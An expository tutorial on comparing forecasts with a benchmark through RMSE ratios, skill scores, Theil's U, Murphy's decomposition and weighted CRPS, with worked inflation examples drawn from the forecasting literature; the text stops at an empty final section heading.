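# Comparing a Forecast with a Benchmark: Ratios of RMSE and Weighted CRPS

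## What a relative score is and how to read one

A relative score is the average error of one set of forecasts divided by the average error of a reference forecast for the same outcomes. A value below one means the forecasts under study were more accurate on average than the reference, and a value above one means they were less accurate. Economists and weather forecasters use such ratios largely because a raw error is hard to judge on its own. An average error of half a percentage point is poor for an inflation forecast in a calm decade but very good in a year when prices jump.

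### Forecasts, errors and losses

A forecast is a statement about a quantity whose value is not yet known, and the outcome is the value the quantity later takes. Suppose an economist forecasts in March that inflation in the second quarter will be 2.0 per cent, and the statistics office later reports 2.5 per cent. The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, here 0.5 percentage points. The horizon, h, is the number of periods from the one in which the forecast is issued to the one it refers to. In this example it is one quarter, so h = 1.

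The economist's 2.0 is a point forecast, a single number. A predictive distribution spreads probability over all the values inflation might take. It might give one chance in ten that inflation falls below 1 per cent, an even chance that it stays under 2, and one chance in ten that it exceeds 3.2. Many models produce the distribution first, and their users derive the point forecast from it. *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness* (2025), a study of forecasts up to eight quarters ahead, takes the mean of each distribution as the point forecast, scores those means, and separately scores the distributions with extra weight on the tails.

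Scoring a forecast requires a loss, which is the penalty for that forecast given its outcome, so lower is better. Point forecasts are usually scored by squared error, so a miss of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25 and a miss of 1.0 gives a loss four times as large. Distributions are often scored by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number. A weighted CRPS makes chosen parts of the distribution, such as the tails, count for more.

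A single forecast is weak evidence of accuracy, so forecasters average the loss over an evaluation sample of P forecast-outcome pairs. They must fit their models without using any of these outcomes, because a model fitted to an outcome is not forecasting it. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, which puts it back in percentage points.

Call the forecast on trial the candidate and the reference forecast the benchmark. The relative score is then

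r = (candidate's average score) / (benchmark's average score),

with both averages over the same evaluation sample. Taveeapiradeecharoen and Arwatchanakarn (2025), in *Forecasting Thai inflation from univariate Bayesian regression perspective*, write out exactly this fraction for the RMSE. Their candidates are regressions that pull coefficients towards zero in various ways, and their benchmark is a regression that leaves the coefficients almost entirely to the data.

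Weather forecasters usually report the same comparison as a skill score. The meteorologists' guide *Forecast verification* gives its general form as the candidate's score minus the benchmark's, divided by a perfect score minus the benchmark's. For a loss, a perfect score is zero, so this reduces to 1 − r. A skill score of zero means the candidate matches the benchmark, and a score of one means the forecast is perfect. The skill score has no general lower limit, because a candidate can be many times worse than its benchmark.

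### An example with eight quarters

The following errors, in percentage points, are invented. They belong to two forecasters of quarterly inflation who issued forecasts for the same eight quarters.

| Quarter | Candidate error | Benchmark error | Candidate squared | Benchmark squared | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.36 | Candidate |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0.16 | 0.09 | Benchmark |
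| 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.49 | Candidate |
| 4 | −0.3 | −0.5 | 0.09 | 0.25 | Candidate |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.64 | 2.56 | Candidate |
| 6 | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.25 | 0.16 | Benchmark |
| 7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.09 | Benchmark |
| 8 | −0.6 | −0.7 | 0.36 | 0.49 | Candidate |
| Sum | | | 2.27 | 4.49 | 5 of 8 |

Dividing each sum by eight and taking the square root gives an RMSE of 0.533 for the candidate and 0.749 for the benchmark. The ratio is 0.533 / 0.749 = 0.71, so the candidate's RMSE is 29 per cent lower than the benchmark's and its skill score is 0.29.

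Some authors compare mean squared errors without taking the square root. That ratio is 2.27 / 4.49 = 0.51, which gives a skill score of 0.49 for the same forecasts. A reader comparing "a 49 per cent improvement" in one paper with "a 29 per cent improvement" in another should first check whether each figure comes from mean squared errors or RMSEs.

### What the division removes

Taking the ratio removes the units. Restating the errors in basis points multiplies both RMSEs by a hundred, to 53.3 and 74.9, but leaves the ratio at 0.71. One table can therefore show relative scores for inflation, output and interest rates side by side.

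Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, had that problem with American business forecasts from 1953 to 1963. One set of forecasts, coded E, had a mean squared error of 279 for gross national product and 8.6 for spending on plant and equipment, both in squared billions of dollars. National product is a much larger quantity, so these errors alone don't show which series set E forecast better. Simple extrapolation of each series from its own past had mean squared errors of 237 and 3.5, which gives ratios of 1.18 and 2.48. Set E therefore did worse than extrapolation on both series, and much worse on investment, even though its raw error was smaller there. (The investment forecasts cover ten years and the extrapolations eleven, which is looser than the definition above allows.) For industrial production, whose errors are in index points and can't be compared directly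 with dollar errors, the ratio was 0.40.

Dividing by the benchmark's error also removes part of the effect of how difficult the period was to forecast. If a surge in energy prices doubles the errors of both forecasts, their ratio stays the same. Division adjusts for the forecast horizon in a similar way. For euro-area inflation, *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) reports an RMSE of 0.360 one period ahead and 0.813 three periods ahead for a naive forecast that repeats the last observed value. A small time-series model, which predicts the next change in inflation from the latest one, has RMSEs of 0.334 and 0.760. Both forecasts' RMSEs more than double at the longer horizon, but the ratio stays at 0.93.

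Dividing by the benchmark's error only partly adjusts for how hard a series is to forecast, because a series can be hard for the candidate without being equally hard for the benchmark. Mincer and Zarnowitz used the benchmark's error to measure this difficulty, yet they found that the business forecasts did relatively poorly both on investment, which was very volatile, and on consumption, which was so smooth that extrapolation was already close. A ratio of 0.9 may therefore not represent the same achievement on a smooth series as on a volatile one.

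### How a results table is laid out

Published tables pack these comparisons tightly, and the layout takes some getting used to. A good specimen comes from Chernis et al. (2025), in *Predictive density combination using Bayesian machine learning*, who merge the predictive distributions of 56 small regression models into a single distribution for next quarter's US inflation. Their benchmark lets the weight on each model drift at random over time. Their candidates set the weights with regression trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no splits on information such as each model's past accuracy. The evaluation sample runs from the first quarter of 2000 to the last of 2022, so P = 92. Four of their entries for each score are these:

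| Forecast | RMSE | CRPS | Tail-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, drifting weights (actual scores) | 2.581 | 1.316 | 0.275 |
| Single regression tree, all information | 0.910\*\*\* | 0.891\*\*\* | 0.892\*\*\* |
| Arithmetic average of the models | 0.947\* | 0.920\*\*\* | 0.912\*\*\* |
| Geometric average of the models | 0.946\* | 0.917\*\*\* | 0.907\*\*\* |

The benchmark's row gives its scores in levels, and every other row gives ratios to those scores. A reader who mistook 0.275 for a ratio would think it was the best result in the table. It is actually the benchmark's own score, which is small because the weighting scales down the loss. Chernis et al. shade the levels grey, the ratios below one green and the ratios above one red. Other authors put the levels in the top row or in a footnote, and some leave them out, so readers cannot recover how large the errors were.

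When a table gives the benchmark's score in levels, multiplying it by a model's ratio gives that model's score. The tree's RMSE is 0.910 × 2.581, or about 2.35 in the units of the inflation series, and its CRPS is 0.891 × 1.316, or 1.17. Levels cannot be compared across columns because each column uses a different loss. Ratios are more comparable, and here the tree appears to improve on the benchmark slightly more for whole distributions (11 per cent) than for point forecasts (9 per cent).

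Dividing one candidate's relative score by another's compares the two directly, because their common benchmark cancels. For RMSE, 0.910 divided by 0.947 is 0.96, so the tree's RMSE is about 4 per cent below that of a plain arithmetic average, a much smaller reduction than the 9 per cent in the tree's own row. The same division gives 0.97 for the CRPS and 0.98 for the tail-weighted version.

The asterisks show the level at which a Diebold-Mariano test, a test of whether two forecasts have equal expected loss, rejects equality between a candidate and the benchmark. They do not show whether one candidate differs significantly from another. In the figure notes of *Predictive Density Combination Using a Tree-Based Synthesis Function* (Chernis, Hauzenberger and colleagues, 2023), the working-paper version of the same study, one asterisk marks rejection at the 10 per cent level, two at the 5 per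 cent level and three at the 1 per cent level.

The four rows above are a small selection. The full inflation figure has 57 ratios for each of the three scores, and the RMSE ratios range from 0.910 to 1.104.

### Where the ratio came from

Weather forecasters learned early that accuracy can mislead without a benchmark. In 1884 J. P. Finley published results from experimental tornado forecasts for the central and eastern United States, and reported that more than 95 per cent were correct. Critics replied within six months, as Murphy recounts in *The Finley Affair* (1996). The geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that tornadoes are so rare that a forecaster who never predicted one would have been right about 98 per cent of the time. Finley was wrong in roughly 3.4 per cent of cases, and a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been wrong in 1.8 per cent. Dividing the first error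 rate by the second gives Finley a relative score of nearly 1.9.

Yet Finley's forecasts did contain information. In *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, the Australian weather research centre CAWCR rescored them with a skill score and found a 36 per cent improvement over random guessing. Both calculations are right, but they use different benchmarks.

Later meteorologists named the distinction. *Forecast verification* defines accuracy as the agreement between forecast and outcome, and skill as accuracy relative to a reference, usually persistence (no change from the latest observation) or climatology (the long-term average). It justifies using a reference by pointing out that forecasts may improve simply because the weather has become easier to predict. Wheatcroft, in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, notes that the skill score form began as a way of comparing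 point forecasts, and identifies several weaknesses in it. Meteorologists now also apply it to probability forecasts.

Economists reached the same idea through Henri Theil, who worked at the Dutch government's Central Planning Bureau from 1952 to 1955. His assignment was a new econometric model of the Netherlands, and he recalled in *Econometric Research in the Early 1950s* (1990) that he decided to also study how well such models predict. Theil (1960), in *Forecasting in Its Relation to Government Policy-Making*, compared 134 of the Bureau's forecasts with two naive rules, one predicting no change and the other repeating last year's change. The Bureau's forecasts were more accurate than either rule. In a smaller set of 44 preliminary forecasts, about 80 per cent were closer to the actual change than the no-change rule was. This is the same kind of count as the five quarters out of eight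 above.

Theil then defined the "failure" of a forecast as the welfare a policy-maker loses by acting on it, scaled so that a perfect forecast scores zero and a no-change forecast scores one. With the quadratic preferences he assumed, this is in effect a relative score.

The statistic that carries his name, Theil's U, is simpler, but it comes in two versions that textbooks often confuse. Signorell, in *TheilU*, the documentation for a statistical software function, traces the first to Theil's 1958 book and the second to his 1966 one. The second version, U2, works with predicted and actual changes:

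U2 = √[ Σ(predicted change − actual change)² / Σ(actual change)² ].

A no-change forecast always predicts zero change, so its error is the actual change, and the denominator of U2 is its sum of squared errors. U2 is therefore the forecast's RMSE divided by the RMSE of the no-change benchmark.

The first version, U1, divides the RMSE by a sum that includes the size of the forecasts themselves. It always lies between 0 and 1, so 1 is no longer the break-even point, and it can rank a worse forecast above a better one. The Economics Network's *Forecast Evaluation using Theil's Inequality Coefficients* gives an example in which the outcome alternates between −1 and 1. One forecaster predicts zero in every period but the last, while another predicts three times the outcome and so misses by 2 every time. The first forecaster is closer in every period and has a U2 of 0.50, against 1.00 for the second.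 U1 reverses the order, giving 0.96 for the better forecaster and 0.50 for the worse. If an old paper reports "Theil's U" without a formula, it is best not to interpret the value.

Mincer and Zarnowitz completed the move to the modern ratio by allowing any alternative method as the benchmark. They preferred extrapolations that make better use of a series' past than the no-change rule does, and described their index as a generalisation of Theil's. They called a forecast with a ratio above one "prima facie, inferior". Six of the nine sets of level forecasts they scored had a ratio below one.

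"Prima facie" is a sensible hedge, and a ratio below one needs it as much. In the eight-quarter example, the arithmetic behind r = 0.71 is simple, but it is unclear what the ratio measures, because the candidate was closer in only five quarters and a single quarter accounts for 2.56 of the benchmark's 4.49. The ratio may also be quite uncertain. *Forecast verification* warns that skill scores can be unstable in small samples, and eight quarters is a very small one. It is also unclear how far the result generalises to a different benchmark, to the next eight quarters, or to the model that produced the forecasts.

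## The RMSE ratio: what it measures and how low it can go

Squaring an RMSE ratio gives the MSE ratio, so a ratio of 0.90 means a 10 per cent lower RMSE and a 19 per cent lower MSE. For small gains, the percentage reduction in MSE is roughly double the reduction in RMSE. An MSE skill score of S converts to an RMSE skill score of 1 − √(1 − S). This conversion appears in the World Meteorological Organization's *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)*, a set of rules for scoring forecasts from a month to two years ahead, which uses the MSE skill score as its headline score for point forecasts.

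When the benchmark forecasts a mean, 1 − r² is also called the out-of-sample R-squared. For example, an r of 0.90 gives an out-of-sample R-squared of 0.19. The out-of-sample R-squared is negative whenever r exceeds one, whereas the R-squared in a regression table is computed from the data used to fit the regression and cannot be negative if the regression has an intercept. Some authors also use the name when the benchmark is a no-change forecast, but 1 − r² is then no longer a share of variance.

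### MASE and RMSSE

Two common measures resemble relative scores but have a different denominator. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). It divides the candidate's mean absolute error in the evaluation sample by the mean absolute error of one-step no-change forecasts in the training data (the earlier observations used to fit the model). The root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) is the square root of the same ratio computed with mean squared errors. Hyndman and Koehler wanted a measure that still works with a single forecast per series at each horizon, where a relative score has too few errors to average.

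The drawback is that a score of one is no longer the break-even point. A MASE of 2 means errors about twice as large as the no-change rule's one-step errors in the training data, and a good long-horizon forecast can score that. In the euro-area inflation forecasts from the previous section, the no-change rule had an RMSE of 0.360 one period ahead and 0.813 three periods ahead. If its one-step RMSE in the training data had also been 0.360, its RMSSE three periods ahead would be 2.26. The small time-series model would score 2.11, although its ratio to the no-change rule at that horizon is 0.93. A calm evaluation period has the opposite effect and can push every forecaster's score below one. Dividing the candidate's MASE by the benchmark's MASE cancels the training-data denominator and gives an ordinary relative score.

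### The weight of one large error

Because the RMSE squares each error, large errors affect it disproportionately. In the eight-quarter example, the benchmark's miss of 1.6 points in quarter five adds about as much to its sum of squared errors as 28 misses of 0.3 points would.

Without that quarter, the sums of squared errors fall to 1.63 for the candidate and 1.93 for the benchmark, and r rises from 0.71 to √(1.63 / 1.93) = 0.92. Leaving out any other single quarter instead gives an r between 0.68 and 0.72. So most of the candidate's 29 per cent advantage comes from one quarter, and its advantage over the other seven is 8 per cent. The ratio of mean absolute errors is less sensitive to that quarter, rising from 0.80 to 0.94 without it.

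The ratio without quarter five, 0.92, is not necessarily the correct one. Quarter five did happen, and the candidate's error in it was half the benchmark's, which may be exactly the improvement a central bank wants. But a reader who sees only 0.71 will probably assume that the candidate has a steady advantage. An author can easily prevent this by reporting a leave-one-out range.

### The floor set by noise

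The lowest value r can reach depends on how much of the outcome is predictable. Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026) set out the classical derivation in *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models*.

Write the outcome as y = μ + ε. Here μ is the average outcome to expect given everything known when the forecast is issued, and ε is the surprise. Any forecast can be written as f = μ + δ, where δ is the forecaster's own mistake. The error is then y − f = ε − δ, and its expected square is

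MSE = E[δ²] + E[ε²] − 2E[δε].

The last term is zero because δ depends only on information available beforehand and ε is unrelated to that information. The remaining terms are the forecaster's avoidable error, E[δ²], and the variance of the surprise, which no forecaster can reduce.

A benchmark that always forecasts the long-run mean misses all the movement in μ as well, so its MSE is the full variance of y. Dividing the smallest possible MSE by this gives

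lowest r = √(1 − predictable share of the variance).

If 20 per cent of the variance is predictable, the lowest expected ratio is √0.8, or about 0.89.

| Predictable share of variance | Lowest RMSE ratio against a mean forecast |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.995 |
| 5% | 0.975 |
| 10% | 0.949 |
| 20% | 0.894 |
| 50% | 0.707 |
| 75% | 0.500 |
| 90% | 0.316 |

The ratio falls slowly at first. A forecaster who captures all of a 10 per cent predictable share still has a ratio of 0.95, which many readers would dismiss as a negligible improvement.

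The floor also tends to rise with the horizon. Suppose a quarterly series closes 20 per cent of its gap to its mean each quarter, apart from new shocks. Its correlation with its own value h quarters earlier is then 0.8^h, and the predictable share is the square of that correlation. This gives a floor of 0.60 at one quarter, 0.77 at two, 0.91 at four and 0.99 at eight. A ratio of 0.99 two years ahead would therefore be as close to the best possible as a ratio of 0.60 one quarter ahead. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) gives the counterpart for whole distributions under the logarithmic score, where even the best forecast scores close to the unconditional distribution if little is predictable.

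Real series differ widely in how predictable they are. Wan and colleagues fitted the same set of simple models to 97 public forecasting benchmarks and to the hourly returns of 1,000 US shares. The median R-squared was 0.56 on the public benchmarks and 0.0044 on the returns. These figures correspond to RMSE ratios of 0.66 and 0.998 against a mean forecast.

In practice the floor is unknown. Wan and colleagues point out that the R-squared a set of models achieves is only a lower bound on how much is predictable, since a better model might achieve more. The floor also depends on what information is available, so a new data source can lower it. It applies to expected errors, so a candidate can beat it by luck over eight quarters. In a long sample, though, a ratio far below any plausible floor is a warning sign. If a forecast of hourly share returns had an RMSE ratio of 0.5, the first thing to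 check would be whether future data had leaked into the model, because a leak would make δ and ε related and the derivation assumes they are not.

### Wheatcroft's objections to the skill score

A skill score (1 − r) of 0.08 means that the candidate's RMSE was 8 per cent below the benchmark's. Wheatcroft objects to reading it as 8 per cent of the way from the benchmark to a perfect forecast, because a perfect forecast is usually impossible. If the predictable share is 20 per cent, the highest expected RMSE skill score is 0.106, and a candidate with r = 0.92 has already made about three-quarters of the possible gain. Wheatcroft would prefer to measure progress towards the best attainable score, but concedes that this score is never known. The objection is sound, but it applies only to reading 1 − r as progress towards a goal.

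He also points out that the skill score is biased. If two equally good forecasters have errors that are independent draws from the same normal distribution, the ratio of their MSEs over N periods has an expected value of N / (N − 2), so the expected skill score is 1 − N / (N − 2) instead of zero. That is −0.33 with eight periods and −0.02 with 92. The bias comes from dividing one MSE by the other. Ratios of 2 and 0.5 are equally lopsided results, but their average is 1.25. The difference between the two MSEs does not have this bias.

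This matters less for a single RMSE ratio than the −0.33 suggests. Taking the square root cuts the expected ratio over eight periods from 1.33 to 1.07. Real forecasters also face the same surprises, so their errors are correlated, and a correlation of 0.8 would reduce the expected MSE ratio from 1.33 to 1.12. The median ratio is one in all these cases, because each forecaster is equally likely to have the lower RMSE.

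Wheatcroft also doubts that a proportional cut in squared error means much. A fall from 4 to 3 gives a skill score of 0.25 whether the loss is the mean absolute error or the MSE. With the mean absolute error, the typical miss has shrunk by a quarter, but with the MSE, the RMSE has fallen by only 13 per cent. Skill scores based on different losses are therefore not comparable, even though they share a scale. He recommends reporting differences in the raw scores. Chernis et al. largely address this concern by printing the benchmark's RMSE in levels next to the ratios.

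### Murphy's decomposition

Two candidates can have the same ratio for quite different reasons. The meteorologist Allan Murphy, whose history of the Finley affair came up earlier, published a formula in 1988 that separates some of them. It applies when the benchmark is the mean of the outcomes in the evaluation sample:

1 − r² = ρ² − (ρ − s_f / s_y)² − ((f̄ − ȳ) / s_y)².

Here ρ is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, s_f and s_y are their standard deviations, and f̄ and ȳ are their averages. The first term is the credit for moving with the outcome. The second is a penalty for movements of the wrong size, and the third is a penalty for being too high or too low on average. These invented forecasts all have the same correlation of 0.6:

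| Forecast | s_f / s_y | Bias / s_y | Credit | Amplitude penalty | Bias penalty | 1 − r² | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right amplitude, no bias | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| As variable as the outcome | 1.0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| Too flat | 0.1 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| As variable as the outcome, and biased | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.25 | −0.05 | 1.02 |

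The surprising column is the amplitude penalty. It vanishes when s_f / s_y equals the correlation, so the best forecasts vary less than the outcome does. A chart in which the forecast line is much smoother than the actual series may look like a failure, but with a correlation of 0.6 the line should have only 60 per cent of the outcome's spread. Forecasts as variable as the outcome pay for it. With no bias, their 1 − r² simplifies to 2ρ − 1, so they beat the mean only if the correlation exceeds 0.5. WMO gives the same threshold as approximate, because its version of the benchmark leaves the target year out of the mean. (With 30 years of data, that raises the benchmark's MSE by 7 per cent.)

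In an experiment by Wan and colleagues, the amplitude of the forecasts dominated the RMSE ratio. They trained a small neural network on hourly share returns, once to minimise squared error and once with an added reward for ranking the shares correctly within each hour. The spread of the forecasts was 2.7 per cent of the spread of actual returns for the first version and 173 per cent for the second. The second version's RMSE was 1.73 times the first's, yet its correlation with actual returns across shares was 0.126, against 0.046 for the first. In matching runs, a trading rule that bought the higher-ranked shares and sold the lower-ranked ones earned 0.170 per unit of risk with the second version and 0.052 with the first. The RMSE ratio would therefore badly mislead an investor who needs only the ranking.

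### Correctable and uncorrectable error

A user could remove both the amplitude and bias penalties by multiplying every forecast by one constant and adding another, but could not fix a low correlation this way. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, illustrates the difference with stylised forecasters of an outcome whose variance is 2, half of it predictable. The ratios below follow from that set-up, again with a mean forecast as the benchmark.

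| Forecaster | MSE | r | r after the best linear correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always forecasts the mean | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Knows the predictable part | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Sees it with added noise (variance 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Knows it but reverses the sign | 5 | 1.58 | 0.71 |

The forecaster who reverses the sign has by far the worst ratio, but is as well informed as the best forecaster. Anyone who noticed the pattern could reverse the sign again and lower the ratio to its minimum of 0.71. The noisy forecaster has a respectable ratio, but no linear correction can lower it that far.

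*Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) extends this split beyond squared error. It writes the average loss as miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Uncertainty is the loss of the best constant forecast. Miscalibration is the part of the loss that a linear correction removes, and discrimination is how much the corrected forecasts improve on that constant forecast. For squared error, dividing these terms by uncertainty gives Murphy's terms.

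Dimitriadis and Puke applied the decomposition to daily forecasts of the variance of S&P 500 futures returns from 2008 to 2022, using a loss designed for variances. A model that uses intraday prices had an average loss of 1.775, and one that uses daily returns had 2.522, so the relative score was 0.70. The standard calibration test, which regresses outcomes on forecasts and checks for an intercept of zero and a slope of one, rejected calibration for the better model (p = 0.001) but not for the worse one (p = 0.991). The better model still had the lower loss because miscalibration added only 0.034 to it, while its advantage in discrimination was 0.78. In US inflation surveys, Dimitriadis and Puke found that professional forecasters and consumers were similarly calibrated, but the professionals were significantly better at discrimination.

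Solar-power forecasters have turned the same idea into a single score. Mayer and Yang (2024), in *Potential root mean square error skill score*, compute the RMSE skill that a set of forecasts would have after the best linear correction, which requires only two correlations:

potential skill = 1 − √[(1 − ρ²) / (1 − γ²)],

where γ is the correlation between the outcome and its own value h periods earlier. The denominator comes from their benchmark, the best weighted average of the long-run mean and the latest observation. They tested 32,400 ways of turning weather forecasts into day-ahead forecasts of solar output. The version with the lowest squared error had an actual skill of 36.1 per cent, and the version with the lowest absolute error had 33.7 per cent. Their potential skills were 36.4 and 36.1 per cent, so nearly all of the gap between them was correctable.

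Mayer and Yang warn that badly biased forecasts can look skilful on this score, because bias does not affect it. The score also relies on hindsight, since the best correction is calculated from the same outcomes used to score the forecasts. A user who had to estimate the correction from earlier data would usually gain less, and in a short sample might gain nothing.

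## The weighted CRPS ratio: scoring whole distributions and their tails

An RMSE ratio compares only point forecasts. Suppose two forecasters both expect 2 per cent inflation, but one thinks 5 per cent is a real possibility and the other thinks it is almost impossible. Their RMSE ratio is one whatever inflation turns out to be. The CRPS can distinguish between them because it scores the whole predictive distribution.

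### Three formulas for one score

Write F(z) for the probability a forecaster gives to an outcome of z or lower, and y for the outcome. Write H(z) for what happened: it equals one if y turned out to be z or lower, and zero otherwise. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, define the CRPS as

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − H(z))² dz.

At a single threshold, say 3 per cent, the bracket is the gap between the forecast probability of "3 per cent or less" and what happened. The square of that gap is the Brier score, a standard loss for yes-or-no events. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores at every possible threshold.

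The second formula uses X and X′, two independent draws from the forecast:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

The first term is the average distance from the forecast's draws to the outcome. Used alone, it would favor putting all the probability on the median, so the second term offsets part of the penalty for spread. A point forecast has no spread, so its score is the absolute error.

The third formula averages a quantile loss over all probability levels τ between zero and one. If q is the forecast's τ-quantile, the loss is 2τ(y − q) when the outcome y is above q and 2(1 − τ)(q − y) when it is below. For the 0.9 quantile, each point by which the outcome exceeds q adds 1.8 to the loss, and each point by which it falls short adds 0.2. The expected loss is smallest when q is the level that the outcome has a 90 per cent chance of staying under.

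Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, list all three formulas as equivalent. The first can be derived from the second by treating the distance between two numbers as the length of the range of thresholds between them. Averaging over the draws gives E|X − y| = ∫ (F + H − 2FH) dz and ½ E|X − X′| = ∫ (F − F²) dz. Subtracting the second integral from the first leaves ∫ (F² − 2FH + H) dz, which is the first formula because H is always zero or one and so equals its own square.

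The third formula can be derived from the first on a chart where F is a curve rising from zero to one and H is a single step at y. The first formula divides the region between them into vertical strips, one for each threshold, and squares their heights. The third divides it into horizontal strips, one for each probability level τ, and each strip's length is the distance from q to y. To the left of y, the vertical strips have height F, and F² is the integral of 2τ from 0 to F, so the horizontal strips there get a weight of 2τ. By the same argument, those to the right get 2(1 − τ).

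Some authors leave out the factor of 2, including Taveeapiradeecharoen and Arwatchanakarn. That halves every score but leaves the ratios unchanged.

### Two normal forecasts

For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the integral has a closed form:

CRPS = σ [ω(2Φ(ω) − 1) + 2φ(ω) − 1/√π], where ω = (y − μ)/σ,

and Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density. Let the candidate and the benchmark both forecast a mean of 2, with standard deviations of 1 and 2.

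| Outcome | Candidate CRPS | Benchmark CRPS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.234 | 0.467 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2.44 | 1.99 | 1.23 |

The candidate gains from its confidence when the outcome is 2 and pays for it when the outcome is 5. If these two periods were the whole evaluation sample, the relative score would be 2.67 / 2.46 = 1.09. (Averaging the two ratios gives 0.86 and the opposite verdict, but an average of case-by-case ratios is not a proper score, as a later section explains.)

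Over a long sample, the ratio depends on how spread out the outcomes really are. If they are normal around 2, the expected ratios are:

| True standard deviation | Expected CRPS ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 (candidate correct) | 0.86 |
| 1.5 | 1.01 |
| 2 (benchmark correct) | 1.08 |

Understating the standard deviation by half raises the CRPS only 8 per cent above that of a correct forecast, so a forecast can seriously misjudge risk and still have a CRPS ratio close to one.

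A correct normal forecast has an expected CRPS of 0.564σ. Against a correct long-run distribution, the lowest expected CRPS ratio is therefore the same as the lowest RMSE ratio in the previous section, which is 0.89 if 20 per cent of the variance is predictable. If the benchmark issues only point forecasts, however, its expected CRPS is its mean absolute error, which is at least 0.798σ for normal outcomes. A candidate that copied the best possible point forecasts from the benchmark and added the right spread would achieve a ratio of 0.71. A low CRPS ratio against a point forecast is therefore weak evidence that the candidate predicts the location of the outcome any better.

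### Weighting quantiles or thresholds

The CRPS treats all quantile levels equally. A central bank worried about high inflation may want the upper ones to count for more, which it can arrange by multiplying each quantile loss by a weight v(τ) before averaging. Tilmann Gneiting and Roopesh Ranjan proposed the weights in common use in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules* (2011):

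| Emphasis | v(τ) | At τ = 0.05 | At τ = 0.5 | At τ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Centre | τ(1 − τ) | 0.048 | 0.25 | 0.048 |
| Both tails | (2τ − 1)² | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Right tail | τ² | 0.003 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Left tail | (1 − τ)² | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.003 |

In practice, researchers replace the integral with a sum over J − 1 evenly spaced levels τⱼ = j/J:

weighted CRPS ≈ (1 / (J − 1)) × Σ v(τⱼ) × (quantile loss at τⱼ).

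Taveeapiradeecharoen and Arwatchanakarn use J = 20, which gives 19 quantiles from 0.05 to 0.95. *What drives the European carbon market?* (Bastianin, Mirto and colleagues, 2024) uses the same sum with equal weights to score carbon price forecasts.

The weights also shrink the scores. For a correct normal forecast, the expected both-tails score is 22 per cent of the unweighted CRPS.

These weights emphasize the tails less than the term "tail-weighted" suggests. For a correct normal forecast, only about a quarter of the both-tails score comes from quantile levels below 0.1 or above 0.9. The rest comes from what most people would call the shoulders of the distribution. The one-sided weights extend even further toward the center, giving the median a weight of 0.25.

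The alternative is to weight thresholds. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

∫ w(z) (F(z) − H(z))² dz,

where w(z) might be one above some level r and zero below it. This choice is equivalent to raising every outcome and every forecast draw below r up to r and then computing the ordinary CRPS. Outcomes below r still count, but it no longer matters how far below they are.

With r = 4 and an outcome of 5, the benchmark's normal forecast scores better than the candidate's, 0.80 against 0.98, because it is more cautious and gave a 16 per cent chance to inflation above 4. For the same reason, the benchmark scores slightly worse whenever inflation stays low. When the outcome is 2, it scores 0.0145 and the candidate 0.0001.

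Threshold weights suit a user with a fixed danger level, such as a flood height. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen point out that a common threshold is hard to define when the normal level differs between places or periods, and that quantile weights may then be more natural.

### Why the weight must not depend on the outcome

Multiplying an ordinary score by a weight that depends on the outcome can make a false forecast score better than the true distribution, although it is a simpler way to emphasise the tail.

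The logarithmic score, for example, is −log f(y), where f(y) is the density the forecast gave to the outcome y. This score is proper, but Gneiting and Ranjan proved that if it is multiplied by a weight w(y), the best density to report is proportional to w times the true density g, rather than g itself.

Suppose the outcome is standard normal and the weight is Φ(y), which rises from zero for very low outcomes to one for very high ones. The forecast with the best expected score is then 2Φ(y)φ(y), the density of the larger of two independent draws of the outcome. It gives a probability of almost 10 per cent to the highest 5 per cent of outcomes. Its expected weighted score is 0.613, against 0.709 for the true distribution. A longer sample only makes the false forecast more likely to score better than the true one.

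The weighted CRPS avoids this problem because its weights attach to thresholds or quantile levels, which the analyst fixes before seeing the outcome. At each threshold, the honest probability minimises the expected Brier score. Multiplying the score by a fixed weight doesn't change which probability minimises it, so honest probabilities also minimise the weighted sum across thresholds. The same reasoning applies to quantile losses.

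The logarithmic score can also be corrected. Lerch and colleagues describe a version with a second term, which scores the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome falling outside the region of interest. When the outcome does fall outside that region, this term penalizes a forecaster who exaggerated the probability of the tail.

Even under a proper score, an incorrect forecast can have the same expected score as the true distribution. If the weight is zero below r, two forecasts that agree above r get the same score, however much they differ below it. Lerch and colleagues therefore suggest a smooth weight that is small but never zero outside the tail.

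### The forecaster's dilemma

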